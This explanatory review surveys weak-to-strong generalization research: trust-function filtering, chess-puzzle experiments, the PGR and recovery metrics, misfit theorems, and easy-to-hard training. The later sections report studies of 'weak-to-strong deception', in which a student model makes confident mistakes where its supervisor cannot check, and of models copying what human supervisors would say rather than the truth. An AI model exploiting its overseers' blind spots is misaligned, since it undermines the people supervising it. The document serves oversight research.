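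1. The supervisor answers questions whose answers are known. For each one, the researchers save the activations in its last layer at the last token (word or piece of a word) of its answer. For the smallest Qwen3 model, these are 1,024 numbers.
2. A small neural network, the *trust function*, learns to predict from these numbers whether the answer was right. It outputs a score between 0 and 1.
3. The supervisor labels new questions, and the trust function scores each label.
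4. The student trains on the labels with the highest scores.

A trust function trained on 50,000 labelled chess puzzles separated right moves from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96. When it used the activations from just before the supervisor began its answer, the AUROC was only 0.74, so most of the useful information appears once the supervisor has written its move. Training on 1,000 labelled puzzles gave an AUROC of 0.84, and training on 100 gave 0.76.

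The trust function was trained on MMLU and then used to filter labels for five other multiple-choice benchmarks. Students trained on the filtered labels all scored within one point of those trained on ground truth. However, with the Qwen3 supervisor, the filter's AUROC was suspiciously high on OpenBookQA and the two ARC datasets, at 0.997 or above, compared with 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on Social IQa. MMLU's large auxiliary training set includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, so the trust function may have been trained on some of the same questions and their answers. The SciQ and Social IQa results are probably a better guide to how well it works on new questions.

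**Mathematics.** The trust function was trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, then used to filter the supervisor's solutions to harder problems. The students were then trained by reinforcement learning and tested on AIME problems. With a supervisor that scored only 4.3%, a four-billion-parameter student improved from 10.9% to 19.6% when trained on unfiltered labels and to 22.0% when trained on filtered ones, close to the 22.9% it reached with ground truth.

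The supervisor may have contributed little to these gains. An eight-billion-parameter student improved from 18.9% to 26.8% when it trained on its own unfiltered labels, and earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve from reinforcement learning even with wrong rewards. The team therefore repeated the test on problems from MATH with a Llama student, which is less prone to improving this way. The results are better evidence that the filter itself helps, because unfiltered labels lowered the student's score from 45.8% to 43.0%, while filtered labels raised it to 51.1%, against 51.7% with ground truth.

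The prompts listed each piece and its square, and the untrained models scored 0%, often because they failed to write a valid move. The supervisors therefore first trained on 10,000 correctly labelled puzzles, after which the OLMo2 supervisor scored 28.5% and the Qwen3 supervisor 6.9%. Each student trained on 50,000 puzzles. "Random" in the table means weak labels picked without a filter.

| Student | Random | Filtered | Ground truth | PGR, random | PGR, filtered |
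|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 7 billion parameters | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 22.1% | 25.4% | 23.0% | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 27.0% | 35.4% | 36.3% | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 33.7% | 38.0% | 37.0% | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 0.95 | 1.13 |

The filter helped every student. The OLMo2 students still scored 12 to 13 points below ground truth, while three of the four Qwen3 students in the table scored significantly above it.

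The unfiltered Qwen3 results are very different from those from 2023. The supervisor was wrong about 93% of the time, yet the largest student trained on its labels scored 38.1%, and the PGR did not fall steadily as students grew. The labels probably taught the students mainly how to write an answer, which even a wrong move can do. The four-billion-parameter student scored 4.0% after training on 5,000 correct labels and 28.4% after 10,000, but only 36.3% after 50,000. The sudden early jump looks more like learning the answer format than gradually learning chess.

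Uzunoğlu and colleagues also investigated how filtered weak labels could beat correct ones. The filter favoured easier puzzles, so they tried weakly labelled puzzles chosen at random with the same mix of difficulty, which helped the two smaller students but not the two larger ones. They then kept the filtered puzzles and replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, which changed about 5% of the labels. The 14-billion-parameter student's score dropped only from 44.1% to 43.6%. Randomly chosen puzzles with correct labels gave 39.9%, so most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter selected. The small drop suggests that some of the supervisor's "wrong" moves were good alternatives, and an analysis with Stockfish supported this.

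The same filter can also be used in bootstrapping, where each trained student supervises the next. The team started with the smallest Qwen3 model. Without the filter, bootstrapping raised the final 14-billion-parameter student only from 38.1% to 39.1%. The 2023 explanation would predict such a small gain, since a single jump already recovered nearly the whole gap. With the filter, bootstrapping raised the final student from 44.1% to 48.2%.

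### What the filter requires

A filter can only select correct labels if the supervisor produces enough of them. About 95% of the moves the filter kept were correct. Collecting 50,000 labels of this quality from a supervisor that is right 6.9% of the time requires roughly 690,000 puzzles. Lichess has millions of puzzles, but few open-ended tasks have that many problems available.

The trust function also needs known answers to learn from, and it doesn't work across task formats. When the team trained it on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, its AUROC fell to 0.56, barely better than chance. They also trained one on about a million examples of ordinary next-word prediction, hoping it would learn a general signal of correctness, but it did not transfer reliably either. This seriously limits its use for alignment, because a developer who wants to filter judgements about long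 pieces of code would need many judgements of the same kind already known to be right or wrong, which the developer doesn't have.

### PGR and recovery over the untrained student

Uzunoğlu and colleagues use their own measure, *recovery*, which starts from the untrained student's score. The question-answering scores of their 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student show how much the choice of measure matters. The supervisor scored 52.6%, and the student scored 79.4% untrained, 86.0% after training on random weak labels and 87.0% after training on ground truth.

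PGR = (86.0 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6) = 33.4/34.4 = 0.97

Recovery = (86.0 − 79.4) / (87.0 − 79.4) = 6.6/7.6 = 0.87

The much stronger student ended up close to its ceiling, but most of its high PGR did not come from the weak supervisor's labels, because the untrained student already had a PGR of 26.8/34.4, or 0.78. Recovery excludes this head start. By that measure, the labels delivered most of the available improvement, but only 7.6 points were available.

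The choice also affects how useful the filter looks. Filtering raised the student's score by 1.1 points, to 87.1%, which adds only 0.03 to the PGR but 0.14 to the recovery. A one-point error in the student's score would change the recovery by almost as much, 0.13.

If U is the PGR of the untrained student, the two measures are related by

recovery = (PGR − U) / (1 − U)

A student that ends up below its ceiling has a recovery lower than its PGR if it was better than its supervisor before training (U above 0), as on question answering. Its recovery is higher than its PGR if it was worse than its supervisor before training (U below 0), as on chess, where every untrained student scored 0%. For example, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student trained on filtered chess labels has a PGR of 0.50 and a recovery of 0.76.

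The two measures can rank the tasks differently. With random weak labels, the same OLMo2 student has a PGR of 0.83 on question answering and 0.38 on chess, but its recovery is 0.12 on question answering and 0.70 on chess. A reader who saw only one measure could reasonably conclude that weak supervision works well on question answering and badly on chess, or the reverse.

Recovery is the better measure of what the weak labels contributed only if the starting score reflects what the student knows. The starting scores on chess don't, because the untrained students couldn't write their answers properly. A fairer starting score is that of a student trained on 10,000 correct labels, the same number the supervisor received. For the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, that score is 28.4%. Training on 50,000 randomly chosen weak labels gave a slightly lower score of 27.0%. Training on filtered weak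 labels gave a higher score of 35.4%, although the filter also needed labelled puzzles.

### How well current models solve puzzles

Chess is useful as a testbed only while models still get many of the puzzles wrong. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), a set of chess tests for language models, includes about 1,000 Lichess puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 55.6% of them, and every other language model scored below 15%. Maia-1100, a small chess program built to play like a human amateur, solved 74.6%. *ChessArena* counts a puzzle as solved only if every move is right, so these scores are not comparable with the first-move scores from 2023.

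Newer models do much better, but their scores still fall steeply with difficulty. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) includes results on 100 puzzles at each of four levels:

| Model | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 84% | 54% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 86% | 70% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65% | 59% | 34% | 19% |

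GPT-5 wrote about 12,000 tokens per puzzle on average. The chat version of the same model wrote about 900 and solved half as many puzzles overall. The 2023 student models had to give their move immediately, so their scores provide little evidence of how weak labels would affect a model that reasons at length first.

Smaller, cheaper models still fail many of these puzzles. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) used 559 test puzzles rated from 400 to 2800. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55.4% of them, GPT-5.6 Luna 31.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 11.6%. All the models did worse on higher-rated puzzles. However, puzzles rated above 2000 required at least three correct moves and the easier ones at most two, so the longer solutions may explain part of the drop.

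Models might have seen Lichess puzzles in pretraining. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids this with 100 new positions, each with a single best move. In December 2025, no frontier model reached 40%. By July 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64.0%, the highest of 55 results. Epoch AI also gave 20 of the puzzles to each of five human players. Two, rated 2400 and 2035, scored 75%, and the other three scored between 40% and 50%. The puzzles given to humans were somewhat harder, since AI models scored 5.4 points lower on them than on the full set. Even so, the best model probably outperformed three of the five players.

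There is therefore still room for weak-to-strong experiments on hard puzzles, including ones that strong club players get wrong. Stockfish solved 98.4% of the puzzles in *ChessArena*, so it can still provide the answers.

### Whether skill at puzzles carries over to other tasks

Lesort and colleagues used six automatic methods to improve the prompts they gave eight models. Four models solved significantly more puzzles as a result, mostly ones rated below 2200. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved the most, from 26.3% to 33.9%. The team then had three of the improved models play up to ten moves against Stockfish from ordinary opening positions, and measured how much worse each move was than the best one available. None of the three played significantly better than before, despite their gains on the puzzles.

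Liu and colleagues found more transfer when they trained a model on chess instead of changing its prompt. They first trained Qwen3-8B on written discussions of chess and on selected games that language models had played in *ChessArena*. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using Stockfish to evaluate its moves. The model's *ChessArena* rating rose from 1335 to 1776. Its score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles about which person lives in which house, rose from 25.9% to 48% overall and from 12.1% to 55.4% on medium-sized puzzles.

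The trained model also did better on AIME 2025 and on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. But the first stage of chess training may have lowered scores on two other coding benchmarks, BigCodeBench and CruxEval. Replacing some of the mathematics with chess during reinforcement learning could also slightly lower AIME scores.

It is not clear that chess itself caused the gains. After the first stage, ZebraLogic scores improved whether the reinforcement learning used chess, mathematics or code. Liu and colleagues compared solutions and found that the chess-trained model worked in more orderly steps and checked its answer at the end. It may have picked up these habits from the larger models whose games it had studied. Separating the two explanations would require a control model trained on the same larger models' reasoning about something other than chess.

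## When the student copies its supervisor's mistakes

On the language benchmarks and the chess puzzles, students usually beat the supervisors whose answers they were trained to reproduce. This is odd because a student that copied its supervisor perfectly would repeat all of the supervisor's mistakes, and its PGR would be 0. A student can do better only if something keeps it from copying perfectly. Burns and colleagues expect naive finetuning to produce a perfect copy if the supply of weak labels is unlimited.

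*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists possible explanations from earlier theoretical work for why a student might not copy its supervisor's mistakes. The student may be able to represent more than its supervisor can. Its training may include stronger regularization, which discourages complicated solutions. Or its training may stop before it learns the supervisor's errors.

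### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a limit on how much of the supervisor's error a student can inherit. They measure error as the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the truth. The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's, so it measures how far the student fell short of copying. Under certain conditions,

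student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. The conditions are:

- Training minimises squared error, as is common when a model predicts a number.
- The functions the student can learn form a *convex set*, meaning that it can also learn any weighted average of two of them.
- The truth is one of these functions.
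- The student finds the function that fits the supervisor best over all possible inputs, and not only over a sample of them.

There is no condition on the supervisor, whose labels can come from anywhere.

The proof treats each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their predictions. The student's functions form a convex region that contains the truth, and the student ends up at the point in that region nearest to the supervisor. Because the region is convex, the straight line from the student to the truth stays inside it. If that line made an angle of less than 90° with the line from the student to the supervisor, a small step along it would bring the student closer to the supervisor, and the student would not have been at the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90°. By Pythagoras, the squared distance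 from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, so 0.20 ≥ 0.05 + student error.

Suppose the truth is a straight line and the student can only learn straight lines. The supervisor's labels follow a line that is slightly too high, plus a wiggle that no straight line can follow. The student fits the best line through the labels, which removes the wiggle but is still too high. If the wiggle accounts for 0.05 of the supervisor's error and the offset for 0.15, the student's error is 0.15. A student flexible enough to follow the wiggle would match the labels exactly, with a misfit of 0, and would not improve on the supervisor.

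### Where the conditions fail

Most weak-to-strong experiments involve classification, which normally uses cross-entropy rather than squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to cross-entropy but ran into two difficulties. The first is that the set of classifiers is not convex. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with a curved function, so the average of two classifiers is usually not a classifier of the same kind. They got around this by giving the student a weighted mixture of many output layers, such as 100. The second is that their guarantee requires the student to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, with the student's prediction first. Standard training puts the supervisor's label first, and the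 order matters because the divergence is not symmetric. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the ordinary finetuning of the 2023 experiments.

The student may also be unable to learn the truth exactly. If its lowest possible error is ε, Charikar and colleagues add a term proportional to √ε to their bound. An ε of 0.01 gives a √ε of 0.1, which could easily cancel the improvement of 0.05 in the example. Training on a limited number of labels adds another term, inversely proportional to the fourth root of that number, so halving this term takes 16 times as many labels.

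*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example that shows how much can depend on this condition. Every input has three independent features, *a*, *b* and *c*, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor predicts 2*a* + *b* + *c*. The student can't use *c*, so it learns 2*a* + *b*, and the misfit is 1.

- If the truth is ½*a* + *c*, the supervisor was right about *c* and the student has lost that knowledge. The supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25.
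- If the truth is −½*a* − *c*, the supervisor was wrong about *c*. Its error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25.

The inputs, the weak labels and the trained student are the same in both cases, so without some correct answers nobody could tell whether the training had helped. This is a serious limitation for alignment. If the conditions of the misfit theorem held, a developer could calculate a guaranteed improvement from the misfit, even on a task nobody can judge. Without those conditions, the misfit guarantees very little. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that holds however the student was trained. With a supervisor error of 0.20 and a misfit of 0.05, it allows a student error of up to (√0.20 + √0.05)², or 0.45.

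*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* requires neither a convex set nor a representable truth. It averages over many possible training runs and gets the same inequality with a leftover term added. This term is zero when the student's predictions match the average of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. In one form of linear regression, the term shrinks to zero as the student grows while the misfit stays above zero, which may help explain why larger students often do better. Nobody can normally compute that average for a real model, so the result is more useful for explaining an improvement than for predicting one. The analysis also suggests that students improve more when their predictions are confident, which is consistent with the success of the confidence loss on the language benchmarks.

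### Overfitting and agreement in the 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues looked for copying by tracking students' true accuracy during training. On the reward-modelling task, students not much larger than their supervisors typically improved throughout. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. These students were overfitting to the supervisor's general pattern of mistakes. They had not yet seen any example twice, so they were not memorising particular examples, as overfitted models usually do.

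To estimate the damage from overfitting, the team tested each student against ground truth and stopped training when its score was highest. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling. On the language datasets, PGR was 15 points higher than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than under the usual rule, which is to stop when the student's predictions best match held-out weak labels. With large gaps between the models, the advantage over the usual rule was about 15 points for naive finetuning but only 5 for the confidence loss, so the loss prevented much of the overfitting. Stopping by ground truth is cheating, because the real task has no ground-truth labels, and choosing the best of many noisy scores slightly exaggerates the benefit.

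The team also measured *agreement*, the share of test questions on which the student gives the same answer as its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor gets 70% of the yes/no questions in a test right. A perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 70%. If the two agree on 80%, they share a wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions, which is at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

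On the language datasets, chess and reward modelling, naively finetuned students often agreed with their supervisor at a noticeably higher rate than the supervisor was correct, so they were copying some of its mistakes. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mostly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few of the best results with this loss, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched its supervisor.

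Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. This surprised the researchers, because larger models have more capacity and these runs did not use early stopping. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the mistakes of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* later measured the copying in open models trained with the confidence loss. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a copy of the strong model trained on ground truth got right, the students answered 71.9% correctly. Since the questions were yes/no, they repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%. Students also improved more on tasks where their mistakes before training differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the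 difference in accuracy between the two models.

### Changing the kind of mistake

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters, starting with a student that could reproduce its supervisor exactly. They recorded a mid-sized model's internal activations on SciQ questions and trained linear classifiers on them. The supervisor used only the first part of the activations, while the student could use more. The student could therefore match the supervisor by ignoring the extra activations, and it nearly did. It scored little better than the supervisor, and the two agreed far more often than the supervisor was right.

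The team then took the correct answers and flipped some at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves. Random flips do little harm because they have no pattern for the student to learn. If 30% of the labels are flipped, the best prediction of any question's label puts 70% on the right answer, so rounding it to yes or no gives the right answer every time. A student needs enough data to learn this, but the wrong labels don't need to be marked.

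In a third version, the team randomly flipped some labels from a classifier that used 300 activations. The student scored about as well as that classifier had without the flips, because it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

The team repeated the comparison on the language datasets. Each set of labels had the same error rate as a real weak supervisor's, but the errors fell on different items:

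- items chosen at random
- the longest items, or the shortest
- the items on which a strong model trained on ground truth was least confident
- the items that this model got right most confidently

PGR varied widely between these sets, even though the labels were equally accurate. With a real supervisor's labels, students often improved at first and then began to learn its errors. They learned errors much faster when those errors were on the longest items, since length is an easy pattern to pick up. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training.

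A researcher could therefore get an impressive PGR just by giving the simulated weak supervisor random mistakes. That would be poor evidence about human supervision, because people's mistakes are rarely random. For example, someone who reviews code without understanding it may consistently approve whatever is neatly laid out.

In the most extreme test, the team gave every question an extra sentence, in which the person asking states the weak supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", as their own opinion. The student could then match its training labels by repeating that one word.

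| Training method | Average PGR, ordinary questions | Average PGR, weak label in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

Almost all of the improvement disappeared. The confidence loss still helped considerably on several datasets, but its results varied widely, with a margin of ±0.108 around the average. In practice, no one would write the labels into the questions, but a model that can predict what a particular person will say is in a similar position because it can work out the label itself.

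### Differences from supervising a more capable model

That possibility is the first of two *disanalogies*, or differences between the testbed and the real problem, that Burns and colleagues consider most important. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they get far more practice at predicting what people think and say than at predicting a small language model's mistakes on SciQ. A future model might therefore copy human supervisors much more easily, and could end up giving the answers a person would give even when it could answer correctly. Copying fell as students grew in the 2023 experiments, but it could rise with size when the supervisor is human, because larger models are also better at predicting people.

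The second disanalogy is *pretraining leakage*. The students' pretraining data probably includes human answers to questions like those in the benchmarks, whereas a future model might acquire a superhuman ability without ever reading a correct human answer, for instance through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues expect such latent knowledge to be harder to bring out with weak labels.

Both differences probably make the 2023 results too optimistic, by an unknown amount. The test with the labels in the questions gives a worst case for copying, but nobody knows how close a real model would come to it. As one check, Burns and colleagues propose having children of about nine supervise today's strongest models and seeing whether the results look similar.

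*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. This is compatible with the finding that larger students copy less, because the 2023 experiments kept the supervisor fixed and made the student larger, while the comparison of 130 models matched each model with others of about the same ability. But if future supervisors are capable AI models, they may share more of their students' mistakes, and students would then gain less from their labels.

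### An image experiment without human labels

Burns and colleagues used image recognition to test whether students can improve without leaked answers. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students used DINO models, which learn to represent images from the pictures alone. Their training therefore included no examples of image classification, and they couldn't be prompted for the answer because they don't take text.

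The task was ImageNet, in which a model names the object in a photograph. AlexNet labelled 40,000 images, and the team trained a linear classifier on each DINO model's representations to predict those labels, without changing the DINO model. The scores are for another 10,000 images.

| DINO model | AlexNet | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
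| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so leaked answers are not necessary for weak-to-strong generalization. The experiment doesn't show how much leakage raised the language benchmark scores, because the task, the models and the training were all different. As on chess, the better student recovered a smaller share of its gap, but the comparison is complicated because the team trained it for five epochs and the other student for twenty.

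The task is also one that people do well. A DINO model may group pictures of dogs together because dogs look alike, so a weak classifier only has to label most of the group correctly. It is much less certain that a language model groups honest answers or safe programs this conveniently. The experiment also doesn't show whether models would copy human errors, since DINO's pretraining didn't involve predicting the outputs of AlexNet or people. The linear classifiers could fit only simple patterns in the representations, which further limits how many of AlexNet's mistakes they could copy.

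### Confident mistakes where the supervisor is unsure

A student can beat its supervisor on average and still do badly on the questions its supervisor can't check. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for such failures when a student had two conflicting goals. The first goal, taught by a weaker model, was to prefer harmless responses. In one version of the experiment, the second goal rewarded the student for leaning towards a harmful response whenever it already did so. In the other, the student also trained on 4,000 examples of helpful responses.

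The researchers examined the questions that the student got wrong only when the goals conflicted. They calculated the share on which the supervisor was unsure of the right answer but a strong model trained on correct labels was at least 75% confident of it. In reward modelling, this share was around 0.2 or higher, and it exceeded 0.5 in some cases with the smallest supervisor. It grew as the gap between the models widened. Some of this growth is automatic, since a stronger model can answer more questions that its supervisor can't. But in the case they examined in detail, such questions' share of the mistakes grew faster than their share of the test.

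Yang and colleagues call this "weak-to-strong deception" and suggest that the student may detect what its supervisor doesn't know. A simpler explanation fits the data at least as well. A supervisor's labels are least reliable where it is unsure, so a competing objective can override them most easily there. The student could then go wrong in just these places without detecting what its supervisor knows. This would also explain why training only on correct and confident labels didn't help, since it leaves the student with no guidance on the remaining questions. Bootstrapping through a model of intermediate size reduced the share only somewhat.

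Osooli and colleagues studied similar failures without adding a conflicting goal. They measured how many of the student's mistakes were confident ones made where the supervisor was unsure, as a share of all the student's mistakes. In these cases, the student's confidence in the response people preferred was below 0.25, while the supervisor's was between 0.25 and 0.75. They used two datasets of human preferences about AI responses, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. They trained each model either to imitate preferred responses or by reinforcement learning, using people's preferences for the supervisor and the supervisor's preferences for the student.

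| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Imitation | Reinforcement learning | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 0.457 | 0.073 |

Students trained by reinforcement learning had the higher share of blind-spot mistakes in every comparison, but the worst kind of supervisor depended on the dataset. To look for a warning sign, the team split the models' errors and disagreements into bias (being off on average), variance (how widely predictions spread) and covariance (how far two sets of predictions move together). The variance of the student's confidence tracked this share most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.929. The correlation was still 0.893 without the most extreme of the eight results. The covariance between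 student and supervisor had a correlation of 0.595, which was not statistically significant.

Part of the link with variance follows from the definition, because a student whose confidence always stays near 0.5 can't make a confident mistake. In the setting where the share was 0.002, the student's confidence had a standard deviation of about 0.12, so a value below 0.25 would be unusual if the average was near 0.5. In the setting where the share was 0.457, the standard deviation was about 0.30. But variance doesn't explain everything, since on HH-RLHF the student with the highest variance made fewer blind-spot mistakes than the one with the second highest.

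Osooli and colleagues call their results exploratory because they come from eight settings and only Llama models. Counting blind-spot mistakes requires knowing which response people preferred, which is impossible on a task that people can't judge. Researchers can measure how far a student's confidence is from 0.5 without correct answers, but the team has not yet tested whether reducing that distance would prevent the mistakes.

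## Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

In the experiments so far, the supervisor answered every question and got some of them wrong. It could instead answer only the questions that are easy for it. The student would then train on easy examples with correct labels, so it would have no mistakes to copy, and the hope is that it would also do well on hard examples. Burns and colleagues call this *easy-to-hard generalization*.

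Easy examples have labels that follow the right rule, unlike weak labels, which sometimes follow the wrong one. But the easy training questions differ from the test questions, which statisticians call *covariate shift*, whereas weakly labeled questions resemble them. The risk is that many rules fit the easy examples equally well but give different answers on the hard ones. For example, a chess student might solve most easy puzzles by capturing any undefended piece, and nothing in its training would correct this.

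Burns and colleagues are unsure which design is closer to the real problem. Human supervisors would probably cause both kinds of trouble, since they don't always know which questions they get wrong.

### Chess puzzles below a rating cutoff

Lichess ratings make it simple to separate easy puzzles from hard ones. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (2021) turned the puzzles into an image-like task, in which a network marks the squares where the best move starts and ends.

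Burns and colleagues trained language models on chess puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300 in steps of 100. They used 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions for each model, or 25,000 at the lowest cutoff, because there were too few puzzles rated below 800. They tested the models on puzzles of all ratings and separately on those rated above 2000.

On the full test set, the models clearly beat the zero-shot baseline, even when they had trained only on puzzles rated below 800. They also improved on puzzles harder than any in their training, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. But above 2000, they only matched the baseline or did slightly worse.

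Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1200 would solve about 15% of puzzles rated 1500 but only 1% of those rated 2000. The models therefore crossed a gap that matters to people but is not very large. A developer who can check results only slightly beyond what people can reliably label might see a real improvement that disappears on harder tasks.

The chess puzzles in *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) each take a single move to solve, so the rating for the whole solution also applies to the first-move answer.

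### Two substitutes for human difficulty

Most language datasets have no such ratings, so Burns and colleagues tried two substitutes. One was the size of the smallest model that gets an item right and for which every larger model does too. If only the second of four models, ordered from smallest to largest, gets an item wrong, the item's difficulty is the size of the third.

They then trained models on items up to a chosen difficulty, always using correct labels and the same number of items. Accuracy on the full test set generally rose as they raised the difficulty limit, so the problem remains even when every label is correct. Large models trained on easy items still often did well. Small models improved at first as the limit rose and then got worse, usually once the items became too hard for them to fit.

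Small models and people may find different questions hard, so the team roughly estimated human difficulty by having GPT-4 pick the easier question from each of many pairs and converting the results into Elo scores. Models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions generalized very well, and their accuracy rose more steeply with model size than in the main weak-label experiments.

Errors in the ranking could explain part of this success. If GPT-4 rates some hard questions as easy, the model still trains on them. GPT-4's difficulty scores matched human ratings and weak models' confidence more closely on reasoning tasks such as MATH than on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as harder, although the extra context can make them easier for a small model.

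A more capable model may not be a better judge of difficulty. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well over 20 models could estimate difficulty for human learners. High ability often made the estimates worse, even when models were prompted to imitate a student of a given level. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), every language model tested had trouble recognising the hard items on a large reading and writing test, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

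### How much easy training data recovers

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) measured human difficulty more directly, using school grade, expert ratings, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. They added a seventh measure based on models' errors. Their four datasets were ARC (school science questions), parts of MMLU, GSM8K, and StrategyQA (yes/no trivia questions that require combining several facts).

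The main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. It either saw eight or ten solved examples in its prompt or trained on 160. The researchers compared easy and hard examples by their effect on hard test questions, using the *supervision gap recovered* (SGR):

SGR = (score with easy examples − zero-shot score) / (score with hard examples − zero-shot score)

This works like the recovery measure that Uzunoğlu and colleagues used, with hard training examples setting the ceiling.

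The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. On ARC and MMLU, easy examples in the prompt worked as well as hard ones. Finetuning gave similar results except on GSM8K, where easy examples did worse. The SGR was lower when the gap in difficulty between training and test questions was wider. On college science and mathematics questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade questions in the prompt and 57% with third-grade questions.

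Easy data can even be the better choice. When Hase and colleagues assumed that hard examples cost twice as much to label, spending the same budget on easy ones gave higher scores on hard questions more often than not. On MMLU, training on easy data also gave higher scores when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples are enough to bring out knowledge from pretraining, whatever the difficulty of the test. To check whether the examples only taught the answer format, they used trivially simple questions in the same format. Scores still depended on how hard the examples were, so format was not the whole explanation. But they could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining. Every hard question also had a reliable human answer, so the results may not extend to questions that nobody can answer.

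### When difficulty is measured on models

Human and model difficulty can come apart for simple reasons. An obscure fact is hard for someone who has never read it and easy for a model that has, while models can struggle with counting, which people find easy. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured how far apart they are. They took the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks and fitted a formula from educational testing:

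P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one more unit of ability raises that chance to 73%.

The resulting difficulties correlated only weakly with most human measures. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. Answer length correlated with it at 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Many of the "hard" questions in the 2024 study may therefore have been no harder for the model than the "easy" ones.

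Kordi and colleagues split each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty for models, trained on one level and tested on the others. Models improved most on levels close to the one they had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest level did well on neighbouring levels, but its performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the range. When the training and test levels were far apart, training sometimes lowered scores below the zero-shot baseline. Seven models from the Qwen and Llama families showed broadly the same pattern.

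This weakens the 2024 result but doesn't overturn it. Kordi and colleagues used models that had already learned to follow instructions, so a few examples could bring out less new ability than they would in a base model. On ARC, training on any level brought almost no gain, so there was hardly any gap to recover. They also didn't test models on new questions from the level they were trained on, so there is no ceiling for calculating an SGR.

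Human difficulty determines which examples people can label, while model difficulty seems to determine how well training on easy examples generalizes to harder ones. Training on easy examples is therefore promising for tasks that people find hard but the model can do, and much less promising for tasks that are hard for both. Nobody knows in advance which kind of task an unsolved research problem is.

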